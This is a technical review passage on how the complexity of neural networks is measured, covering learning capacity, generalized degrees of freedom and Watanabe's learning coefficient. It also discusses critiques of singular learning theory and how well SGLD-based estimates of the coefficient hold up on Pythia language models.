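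To estimate learning capacity, they trained 100 networks at each of about 15 sample sizes, fitted a smooth curve to the test losses and took its slope. The table gives their results at the largest sample sizes, which were 50,000 for the image datasets and 2 million for WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text.

| Network | Dataset | Weights | Learning capacity | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
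| Fully connected, 100 hidden units | MNIST | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 | 0.09 |
| LeNet (convolutional) | MNIST | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 | 0.04 |
| AllCNN (convolutional) | CIFAR-10 | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 | 0.53 |
| Wide residual network | CIFAR-10 | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 | 0.43 |
| Recurrent network | WikiText-2 | 13,480,817 | 5,777 ± 1,151 | 5.53 |
| LSTM (recurrent, with memory cells) | WikiText-2 | 13,962,014 | 14,762 ± 2,345 | 4.86 |

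The capacities are less than 2% of the number of weights in every case. Each determined direction contributes only one half to the capacity, so the number of determined directions is at least twice the capacity, or about 1,200 for the fully connected network. Even after this correction, the data determine only a small fraction of the weights.

Comparisons between architectures are much less reliable. A learning capacity of 609 means that doubling the data from 25,000 to 50,000 examples would reduce the test loss by about 0.012 if the capacity stayed constant. The uncertainty in that network's test loss is 0.01, which helps explain why the uncertainty in its capacity is almost as large as the estimate. We therefore can't tell from these figures which of the two MNIST networks has the larger capacity.

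Chen and colleagues propose choosing the model with the smaller learning capacity because it should have the lower test loss. Across architectures at a fixed sample size, the rank correlation between capacity and test loss was at best weak on MNIST (0.40) and CIFAR-10 (0.22), and absent on WikiText-2 ($-0.03$). In the table, the better network has the larger capacity on both CIFAR-10 and WikiText-2. At small sample sizes, all the architectures had about the same capacity, so it could not be used to choose between them.

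Harder tasks also raise the capacity. The same fully connected network, trained on four synthetic tasks, had a capacity ranging from 70 on the easiest to 1,117 on the hardest. A higher capacity on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST may therefore reflect the data as much as the networks.

### Effective degrees of freedom

In ordinary linear regression, the number of coefficients equals the total sensitivity of the fitted values to the observed ones. Jianming Ye generalized this to any fitting procedure. If $y_i$ is an observation with mean $m_i$ and $\hat y_i$ is the fitted value, the generalized degrees of freedom are

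$$\mathrm{GDF} = \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\hat y_i]}{\partial m_i}.$$

A procedure that ignores the data scores 0, and one that reproduces every observation scores $n$. For linear regression with a Gaussian prior on the weights, the sum equals MacKay's count. The two differ in neural networks, because changing an observation can move the solution far, and not just along the directions of the local curvature.

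In *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, Zhou and Landsittel (2026) adapt the idea to yes-or-no labels, which cannot change by a small amount. They flip a few labels, retrain the network, and repeat until they have flipped every label many times. They then regress each fitted value on its own label and add up the slopes. In one set of simulations, the 200 labels were random and unrelated to the inputs, so the networks could learn only noise. The table shows networks with 10 hidden units and either weaker (0.01) or stronger (0.1) weight decay.

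| Inputs | Weights | GDF, decay 0.01 | GDF, decay 0.1 | Cross-validation estimate, decay 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 binary | 41 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 4 binary | 61 | 15.1 | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| 2 continuous | 41 | 39.1 | 6.6 | 57.4 |
| 8 continuous | 101 | 178.4 | 116.4 | 403.6 |

Two binary inputs have only four possible combinations, so a network can produce at most four different fitted values, however many weights it has. The network with two binary inputs scores 3.7, close to this limit, and the one with four binary inputs scores close to its limit of 16. With two continuous inputs, a network with the same 41 weights scores 39.1. The network with eight continuous inputs has 178 degrees of freedom, more than its 101 weights. This is possible because each retraining can reshape the hidden units to fit the new labels.

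The last column of the table gives another estimate of the effective number of parameters, the log-likelihood of the training data minus the cross-validated log-likelihood. It agrees with GDF for the simplest networks but is more than twice as large for the most flexible one, where it also exceeds the number of observations. In further simulations with 200, 500 and 1,000 observations, GDF generally rose slightly with the sample size, while the cross-validation estimate generally fell. Two studies using different estimates could therefore correctly report opposite effects of more data on the "effective number of parameters".

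Zhou and Landsittel argue that GDF is the more robust of the two because it doesn't assume that the model's likelihood is correct. Its standard errors were also much smaller. The main obstacle is that each estimate in the table took about 1,000 rounds of training, which is infeasible for a large network.

### Which definitions escape the rescaling problem

| Definition | What it describes | Effect of rescaling a ReLU unit in a trained network |
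|---|---|---|
| MacKay's count | one trained solution | changes |
| Local effective dimension | one trained solution | changes, unless all the Fisher eigenvalues scale together |
| Effective dimension over a region | an architecture and a range of weights | none, but the units of the weights matter |
| Learning capacity | a training method and a source of data | none |
| Generalized degrees of freedom | a training method and a dataset | none |

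Rescaling does not affect learning capacity or generalized degrees of freedom, because both depend only on predictions. They can therefore also be used to compare networks with other kinds of model, and Chen and colleagues estimated the learning capacity of random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers. But both measures require retraining many times, so they describe what a training method does with a kind of data. They cannot be used to tell whether one set of trained weights is more complex than another, or whether a network became more complex between two checkpoints. The definitions that do apply to a single set of weights give values that rescaling can change.

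## The learning coefficient

The learning coefficient, written $\lambda$, gives a single trained network a value that rescaling does not change, unlike MacKay's count and the local effective dimension. Sumio Watanabe introduced it in 2001 as part of singular learning theory, which extends Bayesian statistics to singular models.

### Volume near a solution

Take a trained solution $w^*$ and a small region around it in which no weights have a lower loss. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the weights in that region whose average loss exceeds the solution's by at most $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero,

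$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, the whole number $m$ is its multiplicity, and $c$ is a constant. Watanabe proved that the volume takes this form if the loss is analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. When $m = 1$, halving $\varepsilon$ divides the volume by $2^\lambda$. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes $\lambda$ as the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error.

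The table gives some small cases, with each weight between $-1$ and 1 and the solution at zero.

| Excess loss | Volume for small $\varepsilon$ | $\lambda$ | $m$ | Hessian at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| $w^4$ | $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| $w_1^2 + \dots + w_d^2$ | proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$ | $d/2$ | 1 | twice the identity |
| $u^2v^2$ | $4\varepsilon^{1/2}\left(1 + \tfrac12\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right)$ | 1/2 | 2 | zero matrix |
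| $u^2v^4$ | about $8\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 | 1 | zero matrix |

Each well-determined weight adds one half to the learning coefficient $\lambda$, so a regular model with $d$ weights has $\lambda = d/2$. For the loss $u^2v^2$, the low-loss region is a cross around the two axes, and its narrowing arms add a logarithmic factor to its volume.

The Hessian at the origin is zero for both $u^2v^2$ and $u^2v^4$, so it cannot distinguish them. But the areas where the loss is below $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ are 0.004 and 0.080, which differ by a factor of about 20. Half the rank of the Hessian is a lower bound on $\lambda$. The bound is exact if the loss is locally a sum of squares. For example, a solution with ten weights where the loss is locally a sum of eight squares has $\lambda = 4$.

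### Calculating the coefficient

Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, describes the general method. We look for new variables $u_1, \dots, u_d$ in which the excess loss is a single product $u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}$ and the volume element gains a factor $|u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}|$. Then

$$\lambda = \min_j \frac{h_j+1}{2k_j},$$

and $m$ is the number of variables that attain the minimum. If several overlapping sets of variables are needed to cover the solutions, we take the smallest $\lambda$ and the largest $m$ that goes with it. For the loss $u^2+v^2$, writing $u = r$ and $v = rt$ gives $r^2(1+t^2)$ with volume element $|r|\,dr\,dt$, so $\lambda = (1+1)/2 = 1$. A theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 guarantees that suitable variables exist.

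Two rules shorten many calculations. If two losses depend on separate sets of weights, the coefficient of their sum is the sum of their coefficients, and the coefficient of their product is the smaller of the two.

In the two-weight model $f(x) = abx$, with loss $(ab-1)^2$, we can replace the coordinates $(a,b)$ near any solution with $(c,a)$, where $c = ab$. The loss becomes $(c-1)^2$, which depends on only one coordinate, so every solution has $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 1$. This includes $(1,1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$, whose Hessian traces differ by a factor of fifty. The one-weight model $g(x) = cx$ also has $\lambda = 1/2$. Rescaling the weights still changes the constant in the volume formula. In small balls of equal radius, the low-loss area around $(1,1)$ is about seven times that around $(10, 0.1)$.

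Finding the right variables for a real network is rarely feasible. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives the first algorithm that works for every polynomial loss in two weights. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds for one family of larger models. For most networks, researchers have to estimate $\lambda$ by sampling.

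### Local and global coefficients

Watanabe's original coefficient is global. It uses the volume of all weights whose loss is close to the model's minimum, so it describes an architecture together with a data distribution. Lau and colleagues define the local learning coefficient (LLC) by restricting the volume to a neighbourhood of one solution, which must be a local minimum. At a saddle point, some nearby weights have lower loss, so the volume does not shrink to zero, as Levine notes. The global coefficient is the smallest LLC among the best solutions.

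Two weight settings that compute the same function can have different LLCs. Suppose a model computes $uv^2x$ and the true output is zero plus noise, so that the excess loss is proportional to $u^2v^4$. The settings $(u,v) = (0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ both output zero for every input. Near $(0,1)$ the loss behaves like $u^2$, so the LLC is 1/2. Near $(1,0)$ it behaves like $v^4$, so the LLC is 1/4. Smooth symmetries leave the LLC unchanged, but no such symmetry connects these two points. The LLC can therefore depend on which of several equivalent settings training reaches.

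### Coordinates, sample size and temperature

The proof that $\lambda$ survives a change of coordinates is short. Suppose the change is smooth and has a smooth inverse. In a small region, it multiplies volumes by a factor that always lies between two positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. The new volume $\tilde V$ then satisfies

$$c_1V(\varepsilon) \le \tilde V(\varepsilon) \le c_2V(\varepsilon),$$

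so only the constant in the volume formula can change, and $\lambda$ and $m$ stay the same. The argument also covers symmetries such as ReLU rescaling, the mixing of queries and keys in attention, and the softmax shift. Each carries the neighbourhood of one solution smoothly onto the neighbourhood of another without changing the loss. Lau and colleagues stress that the limit is essential, because the volume at any fixed $\varepsilon$ is not invariant.

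The inverse must be smooth too. In the one-weight model with loss $c^2$, writing $c = u^3$ turns the loss into $u^6$, and $\lambda$ falls from 1/2 to 1/6. The inverse, a cube root, is not smooth because its slope is infinite at zero. Converting the prior along with the weight restores the original value. A flat prior on $c$ becomes a density proportional to $u^2$, so $h = 2$, $k = 3$ and $\lambda = 3/6 = 1/2$.

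Strictly, $\lambda$ depends on both the loss and the prior, but a prior that is positive and smooth at the solution does not change it. The Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to the square root of the Fisher matrix's determinant, is zero at singular points. Watanabe notes that this prior raises $\lambda$ to at least $d/2$ in singular models.

The definition uses the average loss over the true distribution and includes neither the sample size $n$ nor the inverse temperature $\beta$. Multiplying the loss by $\beta$ multiplies the volume by $\beta^{-\lambda}$, which again changes only the constant. The data distribution matters because it determines the loss.

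### Free energy and generalization error

Watanabe's main results connect $\lambda$ to Bayesian learning. The free energy of a model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the data, averaged over the prior:

$$F_n = -\log\int \varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}\,dw.$$

A lower free energy means that the model, including its prior, predicted the data better. If $w_0$ is an optimal weight setting, then for large $n$

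$$F_n = nL_n(w_0) + C_n, \qquad C_n = \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + R_n,$$

where $C_n$ is the complexity part and $R_n$ is a random remainder that stays bounded as $n$ grows. The $\lambda \log n$ term arises because $n$ examples can hardly distinguish weights whose excess loss is below $1/n$. These weights occupy a share of the prior proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$, and the negative logarithm of that share is $\lambda\log n$. In a regular model, the term is $\tfrac d2\log n$, the penalty in the classical Bayesian information criterion. It is also the leading part of a code length, as *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) explains.

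If the model can represent the true distribution, the expected divergence of its Bayesian predictions from the truth is $\lambda/n$ to leading order. The informal argument is that the expected loss on the next example is the expected increase in free energy, and the free energy's $\lambda\log n$ term grows by $\lambda\log(n+1) - \lambda\log n$, which is about $\lambda/n$. With $\lambda = 50$ and 10,000 examples, the excess loss is about 0.005. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari's learning capacity is a finite-sample version of $\lambda$.

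*Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research* (2024) shows how temperature enters. For a tempered posterior, the expected excess loss is

$$\frac1n\left(\frac{\lambda-\nu}{\beta}+\nu\right),$$

where $\nu$, the singular fluctuation, measures how much the log-likelihood varies across the posterior and can itself depend on $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$ the two $\nu$ terms cancel. At other temperatures $\lambda$ keeps its value but no longer determines the error alone.

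The theorems assume independent examples, an analytic loss, and a condition that bounds the variance of the log-likelihood ratio by a multiple of its mean. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the variance condition is for real data. ReLU networks violate the analyticity assumption, although analytic functions can approximate a ReLU closely.

### A crossover between two solutions

The free energy formula also applies to separate regions of one model's weight space. The posterior then favours the region with the lower free energy, so a better fit competes with a lower $\lambda$. Suppose solution 2 has a loss 0.001 lower than solution 1 but a $\lambda$ that is 50 higher. Without the smaller terms, solution 2 wins when

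$$0.001\,n > 50\log n,$$

which happens above about 670,000 examples. At 100,000 examples, the better fit is worth 100 units of free energy and the extra complexity costs 576. At a million, the figures are 1,000 and 691.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of prediction in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, using a small network that compresses six features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. Its solutions arrange the features as the corners of polygons. The pentagon has $\lambda = 7$ and a loss of 0.069, and the hexagon has $\lambda = 8.5$ and a loss of 0.048. The hexagon determines three more weights, which accounts for the difference of 3/2 in $\lambda$. The researchers sampled the posterior at increasing sample sizes and observed the main shift between polygons that the formula predicts.

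### The argument for comparing architectures

Hoogland and van Wingerden, in *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, their 2023 post, call the learning coefficient "the most principled way to compare different models", apart from the loss itself. Their reason is that it follows from a theory instead of being invented for the purpose. They do not spell out an argument for models with different architectures, but Watanabe's results supply one if five premises hold:

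1. Both models learn from the same true distribution, so the entropy of the data cancels.
2. Both can represent that distribution exactly, so neither has a minimum divergence above zero.
3. Both see the same number of examples.
4. That number is large enough for $\lambda\log n$ to outweigh the remaining terms.
5. Both learn by Bayesian updating, from priors that are positive at the best solutions, and predict with the average over the posterior.

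The free energies of models A and B then differ by about $(\lambda_A - \lambda_B)\log n$, and their expected excess losses are $\lambda_A/n$ and $\lambda_B/n$. This comparison doesn't require the models to share a weight space. Ratios of $\lambda$ are also meaningful, because a model with $\lambda = 20$ has twice the expected excess loss of one with $\lambda = 10$ at the same $n$.

A researcher can satisfy the premises about the distribution and the number of examples by design. Exact representation is much less realistic, since no network is likely to match the distribution of real text or photographs perfectly. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) covers models that cannot represent the truth, so the free energy formula still applies without this premise. But the formula multiplies any gap in the best achievable loss by $n$. At a million examples, a gap of 0.001 adds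 1,000 to the free energy, as much as a difference of 72 in $\lambda$.

Ordinary training also violates the Bayesian premise. Murfet, who helped apply the theory to deep learning, told Filan (2024), in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, that nobody had systematically addressed the gap between Bayesian error and the test error of trained networks. The closest Bayesian counterpart of ordinary test error averages the losses of single weight settings drawn from the posterior. Its excess is $(\lambda+\nu)/n$, so even Bayesian learners can rank differently on this error than on $\lambda$.

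The argument also concerns the global coefficient, whereas researchers usually estimate the LLC of one trained network. A local version of the free energy formula exists, but it describes how well a neighbourhood of solutions predicts the data, not how well the whole architecture does.

### Skalse's criticism

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, accepts the theorems but denies that they explain why neural networks predict well from limited data. A low $\lambda$ means that near-optimal weights are plentiful. It doesn't follow that the function is simple in any ordinary sense. Skalse's example is a polynomial with 15 weights,

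$$f(x) = \theta_1 + \theta_2\theta_3x + \theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2 + \theta_7\cdots\theta_{10}x^3 + \theta_{11}\cdots\theta_{15}x^4,$$

trained on the single point $(1,1)$. Skalse argues that $x^4$ has the lowest $\lambda$ of the natural solutions, because more directions around it leave the function unchanged, although lower powers are intuitively simpler.

Watanabe's rules do not support this. Suppose the true function is one of the powers from $1$ to $x^4$, and the inputs take at least five different values. The loss then behaves like the sum of five squared errors, one for each coefficient. Each coefficient contributes 1/2 to $\lambda$, as in the two-weight model if its true value is nonzero, and by the product rule if it is zero. All five functions therefore have $\lambda = 5/2$. Only the multiplicity differs, and it is 11 for the constant function and 7 for $x^4$. Since a larger multiplicity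 means more low-loss volume, the simpler function is favoured when $\lambda$ is equal. If we measure the loss only at $(1,1)$, all the solutions have $\lambda = 1/2$.

Skalse's general point survives, because Lau and colleagues give an example that works. Let $f_1$ be the identity function and $f_2$ a random lookup table, and let a model with one weight between 0 and 1 compute

$$w^8f_1(x) + (1-w^8)f_2(x).$$

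The simple function $f_1$ has $\lambda = 1/2$, while $f_2$ has $\lambda = 1/16$, since the loss near $w = 0$ behaves like $w^{16}$. Replacing $w^8$ with $1-(1-w)^8$ reverses the ranking without changing the set of functions. The two versions differ only in how a uniform prior on $w$ is spread over those functions, so comparing $\lambda$ across architectures partly means comparing their priors. Skalse calls it a "type error" to say that a function has a low $\lambda$ without naming the architecture.

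Murfet largely agreed in the discussion below the post. He describes $\lambda$ as a measure of how much it takes to refine nearly correct weights within a particular model. In his view, the theory comes close to explaining how models with surplus parameters can generalize, but not why neural networks in particular do.

Hoogland objected that the polynomial is unrepresentative because it has the same symmetries everywhere. Neural networks also have symmetries that exist only at certain solutions. For example, if a ReLU network has learned a straight line where it could have had a bend, the position of the unused bend can move without changing the function. Simpler functions have more of these symmetries. Skalse agreed that low $\lambda$ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but replied that this is an extra assumption and not a consequence of the theory.

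Hoogland also drew an analogy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes something. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant. He conjectured that the coefficients of two model classes for the same distribution similarly differ by a bounded amount after an increasing transformation. Skalse pointed out that this is trivially true whenever $\lambda$ is bounded in both classes. A bounded difference can also still change rankings, as the two versions of the $w^8$ model show.

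The conclusion of the argument from the five premises is only that, of two Bayesian learners, the one with the lower $\lambda$ eventually predicts better. None of this refutes that argument, because it doesn't depend on a low $\lambda$ meaning a simple function.

### The terms that λ leaves out

Models A and B, used earlier to illustrate effective dimension, show that "eventually" can be a long time. A has 10 weights with curvature 1, and B has 100 weights with curvature 0.01, so $\lambda$ is 5 for A and 50 for B. With a Gaussian prior of precision 1 centred on the optimum, and the average loss in place of the sample loss, the complexity part of the free energy is exactly $\tfrac12\sum_i\log(1+n\mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ are the curvatures.

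| Sample size $n$ | A, exact | A, $\lambda\log n$ | B, exact | B, $\lambda\log n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 | 11.5 | 4.8 | 115.1 |
| 100 | 23.1 | 23.0 | 34.7 | 230.3 |
| 1,000 | 34.5 | 34.5 | 119.9 | 345.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 460.5 | 690.8 |

The leading term, $\lambda\log n$, is accurate for A but far too large for B, even at a million examples. B has ten times A's $\lambda$, but with 10 examples its complexity penalty is less than half of A's, and it overtakes A's only at about 47 examples. The error for B comes from a second term, which approaches $50\log 0.01$, or about $-230$, as $n$ grows. Its magnitude stays above a tenth of $\lambda\log n$ until $n$ exceeds $10^{20}$. The curves for A and B therefore cross even though $\lambda$ does not depend on sample size, because $\lambda$ gives their ranking only at large $n$.

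Constants also move the crossover between solutions 1 and 2. If solution 2 had a constant term 230 lower, it would be preferred above about 417,000 examples instead of 670,000. In regular models, all minima have $\lambda = d/2$, so only the curvature and the prior density, which are part of the constant, distinguish one minimum from another. Murfet told Filan that the constant was "not insignificant" at the sample sizes of the polygon experiments. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that the bounded remainder gives no explicit control at any finite $n$, and develops bounds that do.

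A further problem, raised by Vaintrob in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, is that $\lambda$ depends on the loss having an exact singularity. Adding $0.001w^2$ to the loss $w^4$ raises $\lambda$ from $1/4$ to $1/2$, and any smaller positive coefficient would do the same. At a loss tolerance of $10^{-4}$, roughly the resolution of 10,000 examples, the volume of parameters within tolerance still shrinks with an exponent of 0.26, and the exponent reaches 0.495 only at $10^{-8}$. Vaintrob argues that for a network with many parameters, the sample size needed to guarantee the limiting behaviour could be exponential in some power of the parameter count. Exact symmetries such as ReLU rescaling survive small changes to the data, but near-degeneracies that come from what the network has learned may not.

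Vaintrob's main example is a network that factorizes a matrix whose singular values shrink gradually, as they do in the weight matrices of trained models. No gap separates the large values from the negligible ones, so setting the small ones to zero gives the wrong answer for how free energy grows with $n$. Vaintrob still values the experiments that measure $\lambda$ by sampling, but interprets the results as physical quantities like heat capacity, which depend on the scale of measurement.

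Murfet thinks experiments must decide whether the limit is relevant. He reports that the free energy formula worked surprisingly well at fairly small $n$ in the polygon network, though that network is tiny. Lau and colleagues are more cautious about larger networks, whose true coefficients nobody knows. They find the estimates useful for comparing models with "shared context", such as copies of one network trained with different batch sizes.

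## Estimating learning coefficients: temperature, localization and model size

Researchers estimate a learning coefficient by moving the weights at random and recording how much the loss rises. The estimate depends on the settings of this measurement, although the local learning coefficient (LLC) itself does not. With the settings researchers use in practice, this dependence can be strong enough to reverse a ranking.

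### How the estimator works

Near a solution $w^*$, the volume of weights with excess loss up to $\varepsilon$ grows like $\varepsilon^\lambda$, so the volume at an excess close to $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}$. Suppose we draw weights from a tempered posterior with inverse temperature $\beta$, which favours low loss by the factor $e^{-n\beta\varepsilon}$. The average excess loss is then

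$$\frac{\int_0^\infty \varepsilon\cdot\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta\varepsilon}\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^\infty \varepsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta\varepsilon}\,d\varepsilon} = \frac{\lambda}{n\beta}.$$

Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives back $\lambda$. Lau and colleagues turned this into an estimator,

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right),$$

where the expectation is over weights drawn from

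$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right).$$

The second term in the exponent pulls the samples towards $w^*$, with localization strength $\gamma$. Without it, they could move to a different solution.

To draw the samples, researchers use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. A chain starts at $w^*$ and repeats the update

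$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{2}\left[n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w_t) + \gamma(w_t - w^*)\right] + \sqrt{\eta}\,\xi_t,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $L_m$ is the loss on a small random batch and $\xi_t$ is standard Gaussian noise. The average loss along the chain stands in for the expectation.

The user therefore has to choose $\beta$, $\gamma$, $\eta$ and the number of steps. Watanabe's theory recommends $\beta = 1/\log n$, and the estimator is still unbiased for large $n$ if we multiply that value by any positive constant. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) explains that researchers often choose other temperatures because the sampler behaves better. The update depends on $n$ and $\beta$ only through their product. With $\beta = 1/\log n$, $n\beta$ is about 72,000 for a million examples. Published work on language models has used values of 10 and 30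 for $n\beta$, and the same rule gives 30 for about 150 examples.

### What the estimate counts at a finite temperature

If the loss is exactly quadratic near $w^*$, we can calculate what a perfectly run chain would report. Along a direction with curvature $\mu$, the samples have a Gaussian distribution with variance $1/(n\beta\mu+\gamma)$, so the average rise in loss is half of $\mu/(n\beta\mu+\gamma)$. Summing over directions and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives the formula in Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*:

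$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\sum_i\frac{s\mu_i}{1+s\mu_i}, \qquad s = \frac{n\beta}{\gamma}.$$

This is half of MacKay's count, with $s$ in place of his ratio of sample size to prior precision. A direction contributes nearly its maximum of one half only if its curvature is well above $1/s$.

Suppose model C has 1,000 directions of curvature 1, and model D has 100 directions of curvature 100. All their other directions are flat, so the true $\lambda$ is 500 for C and 50 for D. The table gives the formula's results for three pairs of settings that researchers have used on Pythia, a family of openly released language models trained on the same data.

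| Settings from | $n\beta$ | $\gamma$ | $s$ | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Murfet | 10 | 300 | 0.033 | 16.1 | 38.5 |
| *Compressibility Measures Complexity* | 30 | 300 | 0.1 | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| Ji and colleagues, test of a software library's standard settings | 636 | 100 | 6.36 | 432 | 49.9 |
| Limit of large $s$ | | | | 500 | 50 |

D looks more than twice as complex as C with the first settings, equally complex with the second, and about a ninth as complex with the third. The calculation is idealized, since real spectra do not consist of two values, real losses are not exactly quadratic, and the chains are assumed to have converged. These simplifications do not put the estimator at a disadvantage, and if anything, estimation is harder in a real network.

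The estimate also changes under rescaling, whereas $\lambda$ does not. In the two-weight model, where $\lambda = 1/2$ at every solution, the formula with $s = 0.1$ gives 0.14 at $(1,1)$ and 0.48 at $(10, 0.1)$. This happens because the pull towards $w^*$ measures distance on the same scale for every weight, as ordinary sharpness does. When $s\mu$ is small in every direction, the estimate is approximately $s/2$ times the trace of the Hessian.

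The choice of units also matters in real networks. Ji and colleagues estimated a coefficient for each of the 144 attention heads and MLP blocks of Pythia-1B on a bracket-matching task, moving one component's weights at a time. They compared each estimate with how much the model's predictions changed when they removed that component's output. The rank correlation was 0.64 when they measured movement relative to the typical size of the weights, and 0.86 when they measured it in raw units. The raw-unit version also used a different scale of movement, so units may not account for the whole difference.

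### The Pythia estimates

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* estimates the LLC for nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It uses $n\beta = 30$, $\gamma = 300$, batches of 32 texts and four chains for every model, but varies the step size and chain length.

| Pythia model | Step size $\eta$ | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 14M | $10^{-3}$ | 200 |
| 31M, 70M | $3\times10^{-4}$ | 200 |
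| 160M, 410M | $10^{-4}$ | 200 |
| 1B, 1.4B | $3\times10^{-5}$ | 100 |
| 2.8B | $10^{-5}$ | 100 |
| 6.9B | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 100 |

There are practical reasons for this, since one estimate for the largest model took about three and a half hours on a high-end GPU. But a chain that is too short for its step size stops before the samples have spread out. In a flat direction, the variance after $t$ steps of plain SGLD is about $(1-e^{-\eta\gamma t})/\gamma$. With the 14M settings, the exponent $\eta\gamma t$ reaches 60 by the end of the chain, so the variance has converged to its long-run value. With the 6.9B settings, the exponent reaches only 0.09, and the variance is about 9% of its long-run value.

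Ji and colleagues derive the expected estimate for a chain of $T$ steps on a quadratic loss, starting at the minimum and averaging over every step:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\lambda] = \frac{n\beta\eta}{2}\sum_i\frac{\mu_i}{1-a_i^2}\left[1-\frac{1-a_i^{2T}}{T(1-a_i^2)}\right], \qquad a_i = 1-\frac{\eta(n\beta\mu_i+\gamma)}{2}.$$

Here is what it gives for models C and D, with $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ fixed at the Pythia values.

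| Chain | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 14M settings | 48.7 | 257 |
| 160M settings | 38.8 | 48.7 |
| 6.9B settings | 2.2 | 16.5 |
| Very small steps, very long chain | 45.5 | 45.5 |

Model C's estimate is 22 times higher with the settings for the smallest network than with those for the largest. The chain with the 14M settings overshoots in D's steep directions, which makes its estimate more than five times too high, while the chain with the 6.9B settings barely moves from its starting point.

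These figures illustrate the mechanism but do not correct the published estimates, because the Pythia chains used a preconditioned form of SGLD. This form divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so weights with small gradients move further than the nominal step size suggests. That may offset some of the difference between the models. Equal values of $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ do not determine how much, so the offset has to be measured.

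Published LLC estimates are in the hundreds for networks with millions to billions of parameters. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* lists these unrealistic values as an open problem. It also says that the estimates change with temperature in a way that nobody fully understands. It therefore uses the LLC only to compare checkpoints of a single model, with the same settings throughout, and hypothesizes that the temperature effect does not confound these comparisons. Used this way, the estimates track how coarsely one can round the weights of successive checkpoints. The restriction to a single model rules out comparing model sizes, even where a plot shows several Pythia models on one LLC axis.

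Even the restricted comparison depends on the hypothesis. On the bracket task, Ji and colleagues found that the trace of the Fisher matrix fell during training for every component of Pythia-1B, by a median factor of 9.4, then rose again late in training. If the chosen $s$ is small enough for the estimate to follow the trace, a change of that size would look like a large change in complexity even if the number of constrained directions stayed the same.

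### How far the chains move

An estimate of local geometry should come from samples that stay local. Ji and colleagues checked this on Pythia-1B at four checkpoints, for five components and the whole model, with two chains in each of the 24 cases. They counted a sample as local if the model's predictions were nearly unchanged (a divergence of at most 0.02 nats, among other conditions) and no weight matrix had moved by more than half its typical weight size.

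With the software library's standard settings, none of the 48 chains ended inside that region. At $\eta = 10^{-5}$ the weights had moved by a median of about three times their typical size after 160 steps, and at $\eta = 10^{-4}$ by about seven times. Raising $n\beta$ from 636 to 1,700 did not change these distances, because the noise at each step was hundreds of times larger than the loss gradient term.

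Strengthening the pull did not solve the problem. To hold the weights within 5% of their typical size, $\gamma$ has to be about 700,000. At that strength the loss has almost no influence on the samples, which follow the localizing Gaussian regardless of what the network has learned. Ji and colleagues concluded that the samples have to be restricted to the region directly. They drew weights from a narrow Gaussian, discarded any outside the region, and reweighted the rest by their loss.

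Inside the region, the loss was almost entirely quadratic. At the smallest reported radius, it agreed with its quadratic approximation to within 0.04%. At larger $s$, where the estimate starts to count directions, the first correction to the quadratic formula was typically about 0.03% of the total. So for these components, a strictly local estimate is for practical purposes half of MacKay's count, and any excess in the SGLD estimate comes from outside the region.

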